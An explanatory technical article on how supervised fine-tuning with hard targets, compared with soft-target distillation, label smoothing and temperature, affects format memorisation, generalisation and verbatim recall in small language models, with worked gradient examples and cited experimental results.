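# Why fine-tuning on hard targets can make small models memorise output formats and generalise poorly

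## Background: fine-tuning, distillation and the claim to be tested

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained language model further on prompts paired with demonstrated responses. Developers use it to fit a general model to one job, such as solving maths problems or answering customers, and they often apply it to small models, which are cheap to run. The tuned model usually gets better at the job, but sometimes it learns the format of the demonstrated answers more readily than the skill needed to produce them. It then does badly on tasks that need a different sort of answer. One common explanation is that SFT rewards the model only for predicting the exact word in the demonstration, so the model memorises wording and layout. Researchers who accept this explanation tend to recommend distillation, in which the model learns from a larger model's probabilities for many possible words.

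Suppose a developer fine-tunes a small model on several thousand worked maths answers, each written in numbered steps with the final result in a marked box. A user then asks the model what to buy for a friend's birthday, and it replies in the same format, with numbered steps and the word "scarf" in a box.

That exchange is invented, but Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) reported a similar case in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), on 40,000 English meal descriptions with nutrition estimates. Then they put requests unrelated to food into the slot for the meal. The untuned model recognised 99.6% of these as irrelevant and the tuned model only 10.7%, although the prompt still included the instruction to flag irrelevant input and not to invent a meal. In the paper's example,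 the tuned model responds to "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate value.

The effect is much weaker with boxes, so a model does not automatically use a format it has learned in everything it writes. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) reports that the smaller Qwen3-4B, after fine-tuning on boxed maths answers, boxed only about 10% of its answers when asked for gift advice, facts and technical instructions. The prompts may account for part of the difference, since the nutrition test reused the training template, while a question about gifts looks nothing like a maths problem.

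### From logits to loss

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. To write, the model draws a token from this distribution or takes the most likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next position.

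SFT adjusts the parameters so that a demonstrated response becomes more probable. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstrated response of $T$ tokens, $y_1$ to $y_T$, training lowers the cross-entropy loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns. In words: look up the probability that the model gave to each demonstrated token, take the negative logarithm, and add up the results. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The formula has no separate term for any other token. It corresponds to a hard target, a target distribution that puts probability 1 on the demonstrated token and 0 on every other. A soft target spreads the probability over several tokens.

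The context, to the right of the bar in the formula, also matters. During training, the model predicts each token from the demonstration's earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else, but in use it must rely on its own earlier tokens. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from an AI company that runs a fine-tuning service, describes how errors can compound when the model makes an early mistake that the demonstrations never contained and then drifts further from the text it was trained on. Soft targets do not remove this problem if the model still trains only on text from another source. On-policy training addresses it directly by using text the model generates itself.

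Training often passes over the same data more than once. Each full pass is called an epoch, and Tang and colleagues trained for ten. Many demonstrations also contain a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning written out before the final answer. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the demonstrated response as a rationale followed by an answer, with the loss covering both. So in a 300-token solution that ends in a three-token answer, 297 of the 300 terms in the loss concern the reasoning and its phrasing.

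### Teachers, students and starting models

A pretrained model has learned to continue text from a very large general corpus. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to answer requests. SFT can start from either, and authors do not always distinguish the two. Tang and colleagues, for example, call their models pretrained but note that they are instruction-tuned. The starting model, meaning the model before the fine-tuning being studied, determines how much ability fine-tuning could remove. An instruction-tuned model can usually write in lower case or reply in French when asked, but a pretrained model often cannot, in which case no test can show that fine-tuning removed the ability.

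The demonstrations may come from people, but often a stronger model, called the teacher, writes them for the model being trained, called the student. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) introduced distillation for image and speech recognition, training the student on soft targets, which are the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible answer. The probabilities for wrong answers carry information that a single correct label lacks. For example, a large network shown a picture of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot". They argued that a small network trained on the whole distribution can learn to generalise the way the large one does.

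Language models can be distilled in two ways. In soft distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's full next-token distribution at each position. Hard distillation is ordinary SFT on text that the teacher generated. Text sampled from the teacher gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution, so Thinking Machines treats the two methods as having the same objective. They still differ in how much information each example gives the student. Soft targets can also be built without a teacher. *SoFT* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds them from the student's own starting distribution, changed just enough to give the demonstrated token a minimum probability.

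### What counts as small

Researchers usually define a small language model by the hardware it can run on. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines it as one that fits on a common consumer device and replies fast enough to be practical for one user. In 2025, most models below 10 billion parameters met that definition, and *Learning from Mutants* (2026) still uses that figure. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) lowers the limit to about 3 billion, because the weights of a model that size take up 6 to 7 gigabytes at 16-bit precision and many phones and graphics cards have 8 gigabytes of memory. Experiments on fine-tuning small models mostly use models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

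In the claim under test, "small" has to mean small relative to the skill that the demonstrations contain. A model with 1 billion parameters may be large enough to sort product reviews but far too small for competition maths. Yu and colleagues list several studies in which weaker models struggled to learn from long chains of thought.

People tune such models because they run locally, so private text need not leave the machine, and because they cost less per answer. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) reports that a model with 360 million parameters extracted relations between entities from a text in about 120 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, makes tuning possible on a single consumer graphics card. Tuned models can also do very well on narrow tasks. After tuning, the Qwen3-8B that found carbohydrates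 everywhere made smaller errors on real meals than Google's proprietary Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Two ways to generalise poorly

An in-distribution test uses new examples of the same kind as the training data. An out-of-distribution test uses examples that differ from the training data in some way. That difference varies a great deal between experiments, so a bad score doesn't always mean the same thing.

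*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested out-of-distribution performance by changing one rule of a card game in which the player combines four cards into an equation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the test prompt included the new values. Jing and colleagues instead switched to a different benchmark in the same field, for instance from a set of hard maths problems to the grade-school problems of GSM8K. In this example, the out-of-distribution problems were easier. Before any tuning, their 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 87% of the GSM8K problems within four attempts and only 34% of the in-distribution ones. A model could pass one of these two kinds of test and fail the other.

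"Generalises poorly" also covers two different outcomes, and only a comparison with the starting model can distinguish them. Suppose the starting model scores 40% on a new task. If the tuned model also scores 40%, the training did not transfer, meaning it brought no improvement on tasks, rules or formats absent from the data. If the tuned model scores 25%, the training made it worse at the task. Chu and colleagues' result is of the second kind, because SFT left their model worse at the changed game than before, although the word "memorizes" in their title suggests the first.

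The distinction affects the choice of remedy. A model that gained nothing may need better demonstrations or more capacity, while one that lost abilities may have learned the task well and need only training that keeps it closer to the original model. A single answer can also show both a gain and a loss. Tang and colleagues describe a maths-tuned model that correctly solved a problem about polynomial remainders but wrote the remainder as a capital R, although the user had asked for lower-case letters only.

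*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) distinguishes over-specialisation, in which a model applies one task's format where it does not belong, from catastrophic forgetting, the wider loss of earlier knowledge and skills. Over-specialisation may leave the deeper knowledge intact, but a test that marks any answer in the wrong format as wrong cannot separate it from catastrophic forgetting.

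### The claim in four steps

Spelled out, the explanation that blames the hard target runs as follows.

1. A hard target treats every alternative to the demonstrated token as wrong, including alternatives that mean the same thing.
2. Output format, meaning the features of a response that stay the same when its content changes (layout, answer markers, step structure, typical length), is the cheapest regularity in the demonstrations, and the model learns it first.
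3. A small model learns little beyond the format.
4. The model therefore fails where the format or the rules change, and soft targets would have prevented this.

The parts of this claim come from different papers. *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (2026) illustrates the first part with the German sentence "Ich fange an". When the demonstrated translation is "I will begin", the target gives "start" a probability of zero. In *ProFit*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that by pushing down valid paraphrases in this way, SFT drives a model towards "surface-form overfitting". The idea that models learn format first is older. *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022) reasoned that if every example shares a format, every example pushes the model towards it. It reported that after 300 training steps on a true-or-false task,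 a model answered trivia questions with "True" or "False" 90% of the time. The hope that soft targets would help goes back to Hinton and colleagues.

Each step can hold or fail independently of the others. On a single example, a hard target of "begin" necessarily penalises "start". But if the data set uses "begin" in some places and "start" in others, the model learns to divide probability between them, so sufficiently varied data may partly cancel the penalty. Liu and colleagues tried three reference answers per prompt and got only inconsistent gains. They attributed this to conflicting updates, but the missing paraphrases may never have been the main problem.

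The order in which a model learns things doesn't tell us how much it will learn. Tang and colleagues tuned three models on nutrition data, and the average error on English meals fell by more than half, which the models could not have achieved by copying the layout alone. But the models still estimated nutrients when there was no food, so the format caused errors even though they had learned the skill. In the boxed-maths experiment, the model learned the format and used it mostly for maths.

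A small model may also learn little for reasons unrelated to the target: too few demonstrations, too little variety in them, or a teacher that writes very differently from the student. An experimenter has to train models of different sizes on the same data to show that size causes the failure, and has to change only the target, keeping the model, prompts and training text fixed, to show that the hard target does. The final step of the claim depends on the second comparison because it predicts what would have happened under a different kind of training. It is also possible to accept the complaint about paraphrases without accepting the remedy. Liu and colleagues do this by keeping the hard target but skipping the demonstrated tokens to which the model gives a low probability, most of which they take to be interchangeable wording.

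## Hard and soft targets

Replacing a hard target with a soft one changes only the target-probability term in the student's update at each position.

### The gradient on the logits

Write $q$ for the target distribution at one position, $p$ for the student's distribution and $z$ for the student's logits. The cross-entropy loss at that position is

$$L = -\sum_v q_v \log p_v$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With a hard target, the sum reduces to the negative log probability of the demonstrated token. Under the softmax, $\log p_v$ equals $z_v - \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$, and the target probabilities add up to 1, so

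$$L = \log \sum_u e^{z_u} - \sum_v q_v z_v \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = p_v - q_v.$$

The gradient is therefore the student's probabilities minus the target. A hard target is a one-hot vector (a 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for the rest), while a soft target is the teacher's probabilities. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so a negative entry raises a token's logit and a positive entry lowers it. The entries always sum to zero, which *Distillation with Errors* (2026) proves for any differentiable loss on softmax probabilities.

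Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Logits-Based Finetuning*, point out that the same fact about feet and inches can be worded in several ways. After "There are 12 inches in", for instance, both "a foot" and "each foot" are correct. Suppose that the vocabulary at that point has only four tokens, "a", "each", "one" and "the", that the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, and that the student starts with 0.25 on each. (The numbers are invented.)

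| Token in the training text | Probability that the teacher writes it | Gradient on the four logits |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.60 | (−0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| each | 0.30 | (0.25, −0.75, 0.25, 0.25) |
| one | 0.08 | (0.25, 0.25, −0.75, 0.25) |
| the | 0.02 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, −0.75) |
| Soft target, whichever token appears | | (−0.35, −0.05, 0.17, 0.23) |

When the text contains "a", the hard target lowers "each" exactly as much as it lowers "the". The soft target raises "each" slightly and lowers "the" more than any other token. So the complaint that a hard target treats every alternative as wrong is accurate for a single update.

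### Equal on average

The complaint is much weaker over many updates, because the average of the four hard gradients, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, equals the soft gradient. The first entry of this average is 0.60 × (−0.75) + 0.40 × 0.25 = −0.35, and the other three are −0.05, 0.17 and 0.23. The equality holds for any student, because $p$ is the same in every row and the weighted average of the one-hot vectors is the teacher's distribution.

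*The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Kacuila et al., 2026) notes that minimising either the hard or the soft loss on unlimited data minimises the forward KL divergence, which measures the gap between the teacher's and student's distributions, averaged over the teacher's probabilities. This is why Thinking Machines can treat hard and soft distillation as having the same objective.

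The two targets differ in how noisy their gradients are. In the example, the first entry of the hard gradient averages −0.35, but on any one sample it is either −0.75 or 0.25. Summed over the four logits, the variance of the hard gradient is 0.54, while the squared length of the average gradient is 0.21. If the teacher had put 0.97 on one token and 0.01 on each of the others, the variance would have been about 0.06. The two targets therefore differ most when several continuations are plausible, and hardly at all when the next token is nearly certain.

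*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) compared hard and soft targets on a set of agent tasks. One student learned from a single token sampled from the teacher at each position, and the other learned from the teacher's full distribution at the same positions. The student trained on sampled tokens recovered on average 84.2% of the improvement that a model gets from having the relevant experience in its prompt, while the student trained on full distributions recovered 82.0%. The paper kept sampled tokens as its default because they worked as well and used far less memory.

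The equality depends on who wrote the text. If people wrote the demonstrations, hard targets estimate how those people write, while soft targets convey how the teacher would have continued. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, trained students on a teacher's probabilities at each position of ordinary web pages. The equality also fails if a developer samples from the teacher but keeps only the answers that reach the right result, because the remaining text no longer follows the teacher's distribution. In both cases, hard and soft targets differ in more than noise.

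### One continuation per prefix

Noise in hard targets averages out only if the student is trained on many continuations of the same prefix, which fine-tuning data rarely provide. Each prefix includes the prompt and all the text generated so far. Prompts in a fine-tuning set seldom repeat, so nearly every prefix occurs once, with one continuation.

*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) describes a training set as a list of distinct contexts, each paired with the frequencies of the tokens that follow it. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) points out that the loss cannot fall below the average entropy of those frequencies, which measures how spread out they are. For a context that occurs once, the one observed token has a frequency of 100% and the entropy is zero, so the loss keeps falling as the probability the model assigns to that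 token approaches 100%.

If training could adjust the four logits directly, with a step size of 1, and the text had "a" on every pass, the hard target would raise the probability of "a" from 0.25 to 0.48 on the first step, to 0.80 by the fourth and to 0.92 by the tenth. The soft target would move it towards 0.60 and no further, because the gradient vanishes once the student matches the teacher. With the hard target, a student that already matches the teacher still gets a gradient of (−0.40, 0.30, 0.08, 0.02) when the text has "a". In fresh samples, the gradients from other draws would cancel this one, but a second epoch over the same text repeats it.

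A real model computes the logits for all prefixes from the same parameters, so prefixes with similar internal representations get similar predictions. If one answer in the data has "in a foot" and another has "in each foot", the two updates partly cancel, and the model divides its probability between "a" and "each" in both contexts. When no prefix repeats in the data, this is the only source of averaging under hard targets, and its extent depends on whether the model treats the two contexts as alike. With enough parameters and epochs, the model can learn to tell them apart by an irrelevant detail, such as a name earlier in the problem, and become certain of a different word in each.

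Sampling more answers per prompt helps less with language than with linear regression. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) shows that in linear regression, averaging $k$ teacher responses to each input reduces the variance of the student's predictions in proportion to $1/k$. But two sampled answers to a language prompt usually diverge within a few words, and after that each prefix appears only once, with a single sampled next token. A soft target avoids this problem by giving the student the teacher's whole next-token distribution even for a prefix that appears once.

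However, a target is sometimes right to be certain. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) notes that next-token frequencies after a context are sparse partly because the sample is small and partly because most tokens could never follow that context. Wang and colleagues build their theory on this difference, calling a position a bridge if the next token has to be exact, like a plus sign in a derivation, and a garden if several tokens would do.

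Students trained on hard targets had sharper distributions, as the argument about single continuations predicts, but they didn't always do worse. Averaged over four reasoning benchmarks, a Llama student with 1 billion parameters scored 23.3 with soft targets and 16.4 with hard ones, while a Qwen student with 3 billion scored 51.9 with soft targets and 52.5 with hard ones. A fixed mixture of the two losses did better than either loss alone. The paper's proposed explanation is that a soft target leaves some probability on wrong tokens at the bridges, where one slip can ruin the rest of the answer.

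### Temperature and the information in wrong answers

The case for soft targets so far has been mostly about noise, but they also carry extra information, as in the BMW example from Hinton and colleagues. Their handwriting example shows how small the informative probabilities can be. The teacher gives one image of a 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and gives another 2 the reverse. The student can learn from this difference which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s. But probabilities this small barely affect the cross-entropy, so training may do little to make the student match them.

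Hinton and colleagues brought them out by dividing all logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, and higher temperatures flatten it. At 2, the teacher's probabilities for the four tokens become roughly 0.44, 0.31, 0.16 and 0.08, so "the" goes from a thirtieth of the leading token's probability to nearly a fifth. At 20, for the first example of a 2, the probability of a 3 rises to about 0.50 times that of the right answer and the probability of a 7 to about 0.35 times, which is enough to affect the loss.

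The student trains at the same temperature as the teacher, then runs at a temperature of 1 after training. A higher temperature shrinks the gradients from the soft loss roughly in proportion to $1/T^2$, so when training combines soft and hard targets, developers multiply the soft loss by $T^2$ to keep the two losses in balance.

If the student can match the teacher exactly, the temperature does not affect its final predictions, since logits that agree at one temperature agree at all of them. The temperature matters when the student is too small for an exact match, because it determines which errors count most. At very high temperatures, the loss approximates a squared difference between the two sets of logits, so the student has to use capacity to match the teacher's logits for very unlikely answers. Hinton and colleagues found that a digit classifier with 300 or more units in each of its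 two layers did about equally well at any temperature above 8, but one with 30 units per layer did best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4.

The same experiments give good evidence that the probabilities a teacher assigns to wrong answers carry information. A large teacher network made 67 errors on the test digits, and a smaller student network trained on hard targets made 146. When trained with the teacher's soft targets at a temperature of 20, the student made 74. In another experiment, the student's training images included no 3s, so it could learn what a 3 looks like only from the probability of "3" that the teacher gave to other digits. After correction of one parameter that had made it answer "3" too rarely, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

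Their speech-recognition result is more famous and harder to interpret. A network trained with hard targets on 3% of the data classified 44.5% of test frames (short slices of sound) correctly, and they had to stop training early because accuracy was about to drop. With soft targets on the same 3%, it reached 57.0%, close to the 58.9% of a network trained with hard targets on all the data. But the soft targets came from a teacher model trained on the full data set, so the student indirectly received some of the information in the other 97%. That is a good reason to distil from a well-trained teacher, but the experiment cannot show how much softness alone would have helped.

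### How good the teacher's probabilities have to be

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, put the two arguments into one framework. They start from the true probabilities, meaning how often each label goes with a given input. An ordinary label is a single draw from them. If an ideal teacher supplied the true probabilities, the student's loss on a sample of training examples would still be right on average, and they prove that its variance would be no higher than with single labels. The two variances are equal only if, for every input, the student's loss is the same for all the labels that could occur, as it is when only one label is possible.

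A real teacher only approximates the true probabilities. Let $R$ be the student's true expected loss and $\tilde R$ the loss measured with the teacher's probabilities on $N$ examples. Menon and colleagues show that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde R - R)^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{V}\big[p^t(x)^\top \ell(x)\big] \;+\; O\big(\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p^t(x) - p^*(x)\rVert_2\big)^2$$

where $p^t$ is the teacher's distribution, $p^*$ the true one and $\ell$ the list of the student's losses for each possible label. The first term is variance, and it shrinks as the examples accumulate. The second is the teacher's error, and no amount of student data reduces it. The proof assumes that teacher and student train on separate samples, and the bound may be loose, but it makes two predictions that one can check.

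Soft targets should help most when data are scarce. In a synthetic classification task where the true probabilities were known, training on them instead of hard labels gave much better accuracy with a handful of examples, and the advantage narrowed as the sample grew. Language models show a similar pattern. In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) pretrained students with 300 million parameters on web text. After 10 billion tokens, the loss was 2.81 with hard targets and 2.75 with a larger teacher's full distribution. After 100 billion, it was 2.48 with either, although the soft-target student kept a lead of about one point on language-understanding tests. The hard targets came from the web text, not the teacher, so the students were trained to match different distributions as well as having targets with different amounts of noise. Fine-tuning sets are tiny by comparison,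 so variance from hard targets should matter more there.

The other prediction is that a teacher's accuracy is a poor measure of how much it helps a student. Menon and colleagues trained image classifiers of increasing depth and distilled each into the same small student. The deeper teachers chose the right label more often, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities got worse, mostly because of overconfidence, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best student. A teacher that is good in general can also be badly matched to the student's training text. When Anshumann and colleagues used Llama-3-8B as a teacher on a collection of educational web pages, it lowered the student's loss only from 2.99 to 2.98. After they trained the teacher further on the same collection, the student's loss fell to 2.96.

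In worked answers, the teacher may make reasoning errors. Li and colleagues show Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct solving a grade-school problem about ages, where it mistakes a man's age in 15 years for his age now and answers 55 instead of 40. A student that matches a soft target with most of its probability on "55" learns the mistake, along with any uncertainty the teacher had. Their remedy is to add the one-hot vector for a verified answer to the teacher's probabilities and divide by the total. In the inches example, with "a" in the text, that gives 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01. The verified token always gets at least half the probability, and the other tokens keep their probabilities relative to one another.

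Fixed weights like these are a compromise. *Knowledge Distillation Performs Partial Variance Reduction* (2023) finds that a teacher removes only part of the noise in the updates, because it also shifts their average direction. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) concludes that the weight on the teacher should ideally vary with how reliable the teacher is. Menon and colleagues add that the probabilities should reflect real ambiguity in the answer rather than gaps in what the teacher has learned. These are easy to confuse in a language model. A probability of 0.30 on "each" may mean that people often write "each" there, or that the teacher hasn't learned to predict what comes next.

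### Softness without information

Label smoothing makes a target soft without any teacher. It takes a small share $\alpha$ of the probability away from the demonstrated token and spreads it evenly over all $K$ tokens in the vocabulary:

$$q_v = (1-\alpha)\,y_v + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

where $y$ is the one-hot vector. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 and "a" in the text, the four targets are 0.925, 0.025, 0.025 and 0.025. For the uniform student, the gradient is just the hard gradient shrunk by a tenth. Smoothing does stop the climb to certainty, since the student has no reason to go beyond 0.925, but "each" gets no more credit than "the". As *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) observes, label smoothing amounts to distillation from a teacher that gives every answer the same probability whatever the input.

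Label smoothing is a useful control because, if softness alone explained why soft targets work, smoothing should do as well as a teacher. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) compared the two in image classification, matching how much probability the targets gave to wrong classes. Every student distilled from a teacher trained on hard targets beat the students trained with label smoothing. Smoothing made the small network slightly worse, although it helped the large one. In Anshumann and colleagues' language-model experiments, filling in the unstored part of a teacher's distribution evenly gave a loss of 2.85, worse than the 2.81 from hard targets.

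Label smoothing can erase the information that distillation depends on. Müller and colleagues trained one digit classifier with label smoothing and another with dropout (a method that switches off random units during training). The smoothed teacher made fewer errors than the other (0.59% against 0.67%), but its student made more (0.91% against 0.74%). Their explanation is that smoothing pushes all examples of a class into a tight cluster, equally far from every other class, so the teacher's outputs no longer show which 2s look like 3s. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) accepts that smoothing erases some of this information but argues that smoothing and distillation remain compatible.

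The effect of soft targets depends on where their probabilities come from. A larger teacher's probabilities can contain knowledge that the student lacks, along with the teacher's mistakes. In SoFT, Jing and colleagues build their targets from the student's own starting distribution. This distribution adds no new knowledge, but it records which alternatives the student already gave appreciable probability, and training on it keeps the student closer to where it began. Uniform smoothing only limits the student's confidence. An experiment showing that one kind of soft target helps is therefore weak evidence that the others do.

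### Access, vocabularies and storage

Many developers cannot get soft targets from the teacher model they want because companies that sell access to proprietary models usually provide only text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this leaves only hard distillation.

Even when the teacher is an open model, soft targets are difficult to use if the student has a different vocabulary. The gradient $p_v - q_v$ subtracts the teacher's probability for a token from the student's probability for the same token. If one model's tokenizer keeps "inches" as a single token and the other's splits it in two, the entries no longer correspond. Special losses can handle mismatched vocabularies, but training on the teacher's text avoids the problem because the student's tokenizer can split the text in its own way.

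Soft targets also take up a lot of storage. Anshumann and colleagues calculate that Llama 3's full distributions for a trillion tokens would need 128 petabytes, or about 128 kilobytes per token. A fine-tuning set is much smaller, but 40,000 answers of 300 tokens each would still need about 1.5 terabytes. Li and colleagues save space in the usual way, by keeping only the teacher's top few tokens at each position.

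Keeping only the most likely tokens can do more harm than having no soft targets at all. If the stored target keeps "a" at 0.60 and "each" at 0.30 and drops the rest, the student settles on 0.67 and 0.33 and learns to give "one" a probability of zero. Anshumann and colleagues trained students on the top three tokens and got a loss of 3.04, worse than the 2.81 from hard targets. They had to keep about 50 tokens to beat hard targets. They then tried drawing tokens at random from the teacher's distribution and storing how often each came up. With about 12 different tokens per position, the loss was 2.75, the same as with the full distribution, and the gradient was within 4 degrees of the full one, compared with 58 degrees for the top 12. A single draw would be a hard target sampled from the teacher, and each further draw at the same position reduces the noise.

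## What counts as memorisation

Researchers use "memorisation" for at least three different things, and a model can do one of them without the others. Verbatim recall means reproducing a training text word for word when given its beginning. Template learning means reproducing the pattern that the training responses share without following the procedure that made them correct. The third, which can be called rule carry-over, means learning a procedure properly but continuing to apply it after the rule has changed.

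*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes a problem that illustrates the difference. Ten people sit at a round table, and three of them are picked at random to give a presentation. What is the probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats? There are 120 ways to pick three people and 10 ways to pick three in consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12.

After fine-tuning on this solution and thousands like it, a model with verbatim recall can complete the solution word for word from the first few lines. A model that has learned only the template answers a new counting problem with a tidy solution that ends in the wrong fraction. Rule carry-over can show up in a modified question, where the three people speak in a set order and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second speaker must therefore sit between the other two, which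 happens in 20 of the 720 ordered choices, so the answer is 1/36. A model that carries over the old rule still answers 1/12. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, got this version wrong in half of 20 attempts, and Huang and colleagues attributed about 30% of those mistakes to the old reasoning.

### How to test for each

The usual test for verbatim recall gives the model the first 50 tokens of a training text and has it write the next 50, taking the most likely token each time. The text counts as memorised if all 50 match.

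This test can count too much. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, point out that a model can count from 1 to 1,000 without ever having seen that exact text. They propose comparing the model with another one trained on everything except the text in question:

$$\text{memorisation} = \frac{\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}}{\ell_{\text{without}}}$$

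Here $\ell_{\text{with}}$ is the loss on the text after training on it, and $\ell_{\text{without}}$ is the lowest loss that the other model reaches on it at any point in training. If these losses are 0.5 and 2.0, the score is 0.75. The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. In experiments with artificial languages, models with bigger training sets recalled more of the repeated texts but had lower memorisation scores, because they had learned the language well enough to predict those texts anyway.

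The test can also undercount memorisation. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted OLMo 2 13B, an open model with published training data, with only the markers that open a user's turn. They compared its output with the 939,000 examples from its SFT stage. Hardly any of the output passed a common threshold for near-identical wording, but they estimated that comparing meanings with an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors, revealed at least ten times as much copying. One generated arithmetic question had the same right answer as a training example and almost the same garbled working, with 6⁴ written as 64, but different wrong options. Copying like this lies between verbatim recall and template learning, because the wording is inexact but the content comes from one particular example.

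A test for template learning needs new problems that the old method still solves, and separate scores for the layout and the answer. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) describes a program that generates such problems from logic puzzles by changing what one character says, so that the same reasoning leads to a different solution. The test also needs a score on the original problems, which can reveal that a model has memorised individual solutions. In Huang and colleagues' study, MetaMath-13B, an open maths model, solved 32% of the original problems taken from a benchmark's public training split, but only 7% of them after small changes that left the method intact. It solved 5% of the original problems taken from the test split.

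The model in the background section that answered trivia questions with "True" or "False" is a clear example of learning only a template. It had no training text to recall for those questions, and no rule for choosing between "True" and "False" could have produced a correct answer.

To test for rule carry-over, the tester changes the rule and checks whether the wrong answers are the ones the old rule would give. A drop in accuracy alone does not show carry-over, because the changed problem may be harder. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 94% on Huang and colleagues' original problems, 95% after changes that left the solution method intact and 78% after changes that made it unusable. The researchers read 20 of its errors and attributed about 40% to memorisation, so difficulty probably accounts for much of the drop.

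Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, got a cleaner result by training small models from scratch on strings of letters. The models learned to replace each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet and to move the first letter to the end. In one experiment, training covered every two-step combination of these operations except replacing the letters twice. On that combination, the models got the intermediate string right every time but the final string right only 0.01% of the time. Starting from APPLE, the first replacement gives NCCYR and the second should give APPLE again. The paper found that the models instead followed the most similar combination from training, which would move the N to the end and give CCYRN. The models had no text to recall for this combination, and they had learned more than a layout, since they carried out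 the first step perfectly.

The same habit can also produce right answers. Models trained only to replace letters and then move one were asked to do the steps in the opposite order. They got every intermediate string wrong but every final string right, because the order doesn't affect the result. They would have received full marks on a test that scored only final answers.

### Recall after soft distillation

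Borkar and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of verbatim recall under hard and soft targets. They fine-tuned Pythia 12B, an open model, on a million web texts of 256 tokens each to make a teacher. They trained two copies of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia on the same texts. The baseline used hard targets, while the student was trained to match the teacher's full probability distribution at each position, at a temperature of 2. The baseline and student made four passes over the data, and the teacher made three.

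On the 50-token test, the teacher recalled 0.33% of the texts, the baseline 0.17% and the student 0.07%. The pattern held on Wikipedia text and with two other model families, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3, whose students had 1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters.

| Models and training text | Recall: teacher | Recall: baseline | Recall: student | Loss on new text: teacher | Loss: baseline | Loss: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
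| Pythia, web | 0.33% | 0.17% | 0.07% | 2.75 | 2.87 | 2.85 |
| Pythia, Wikipedia | 1.75% | 0.21% | 0.10% | 2.72 | 2.82 | 2.75 |
| OLMo-2, web | 8.90% | 0.40% | 0.09% | 3.41 | 3.67 | 3.44 |
| Qwen-3, web | 3.45% | 0.86% | 0.26% | 3.34 | 3.65 | 3.40 |

The result does not depend on the exact definition of recall. With 100-token prefixes and continuations, the Pythia baseline recalled 630 web texts and the student 316. For near-matches, the counts were 1,104 for the baseline and 502 for the student.

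Among the students, less recall went with better prediction of new text, but the two were only loosely related. The Pythia student recalled less than half as many web texts as its baseline but closed only a sixth of the gap in loss between baseline and teacher. The OLMo-2 student closed nearly nine-tenths of the corresponding gap. The teachers recalled the most and predicted new text best, so verbatim recall is not by itself a sign of poor generalisation. Their recall also occurred without the other two kinds of memorisation, since a million web pages share no answer template or rule to carry over.

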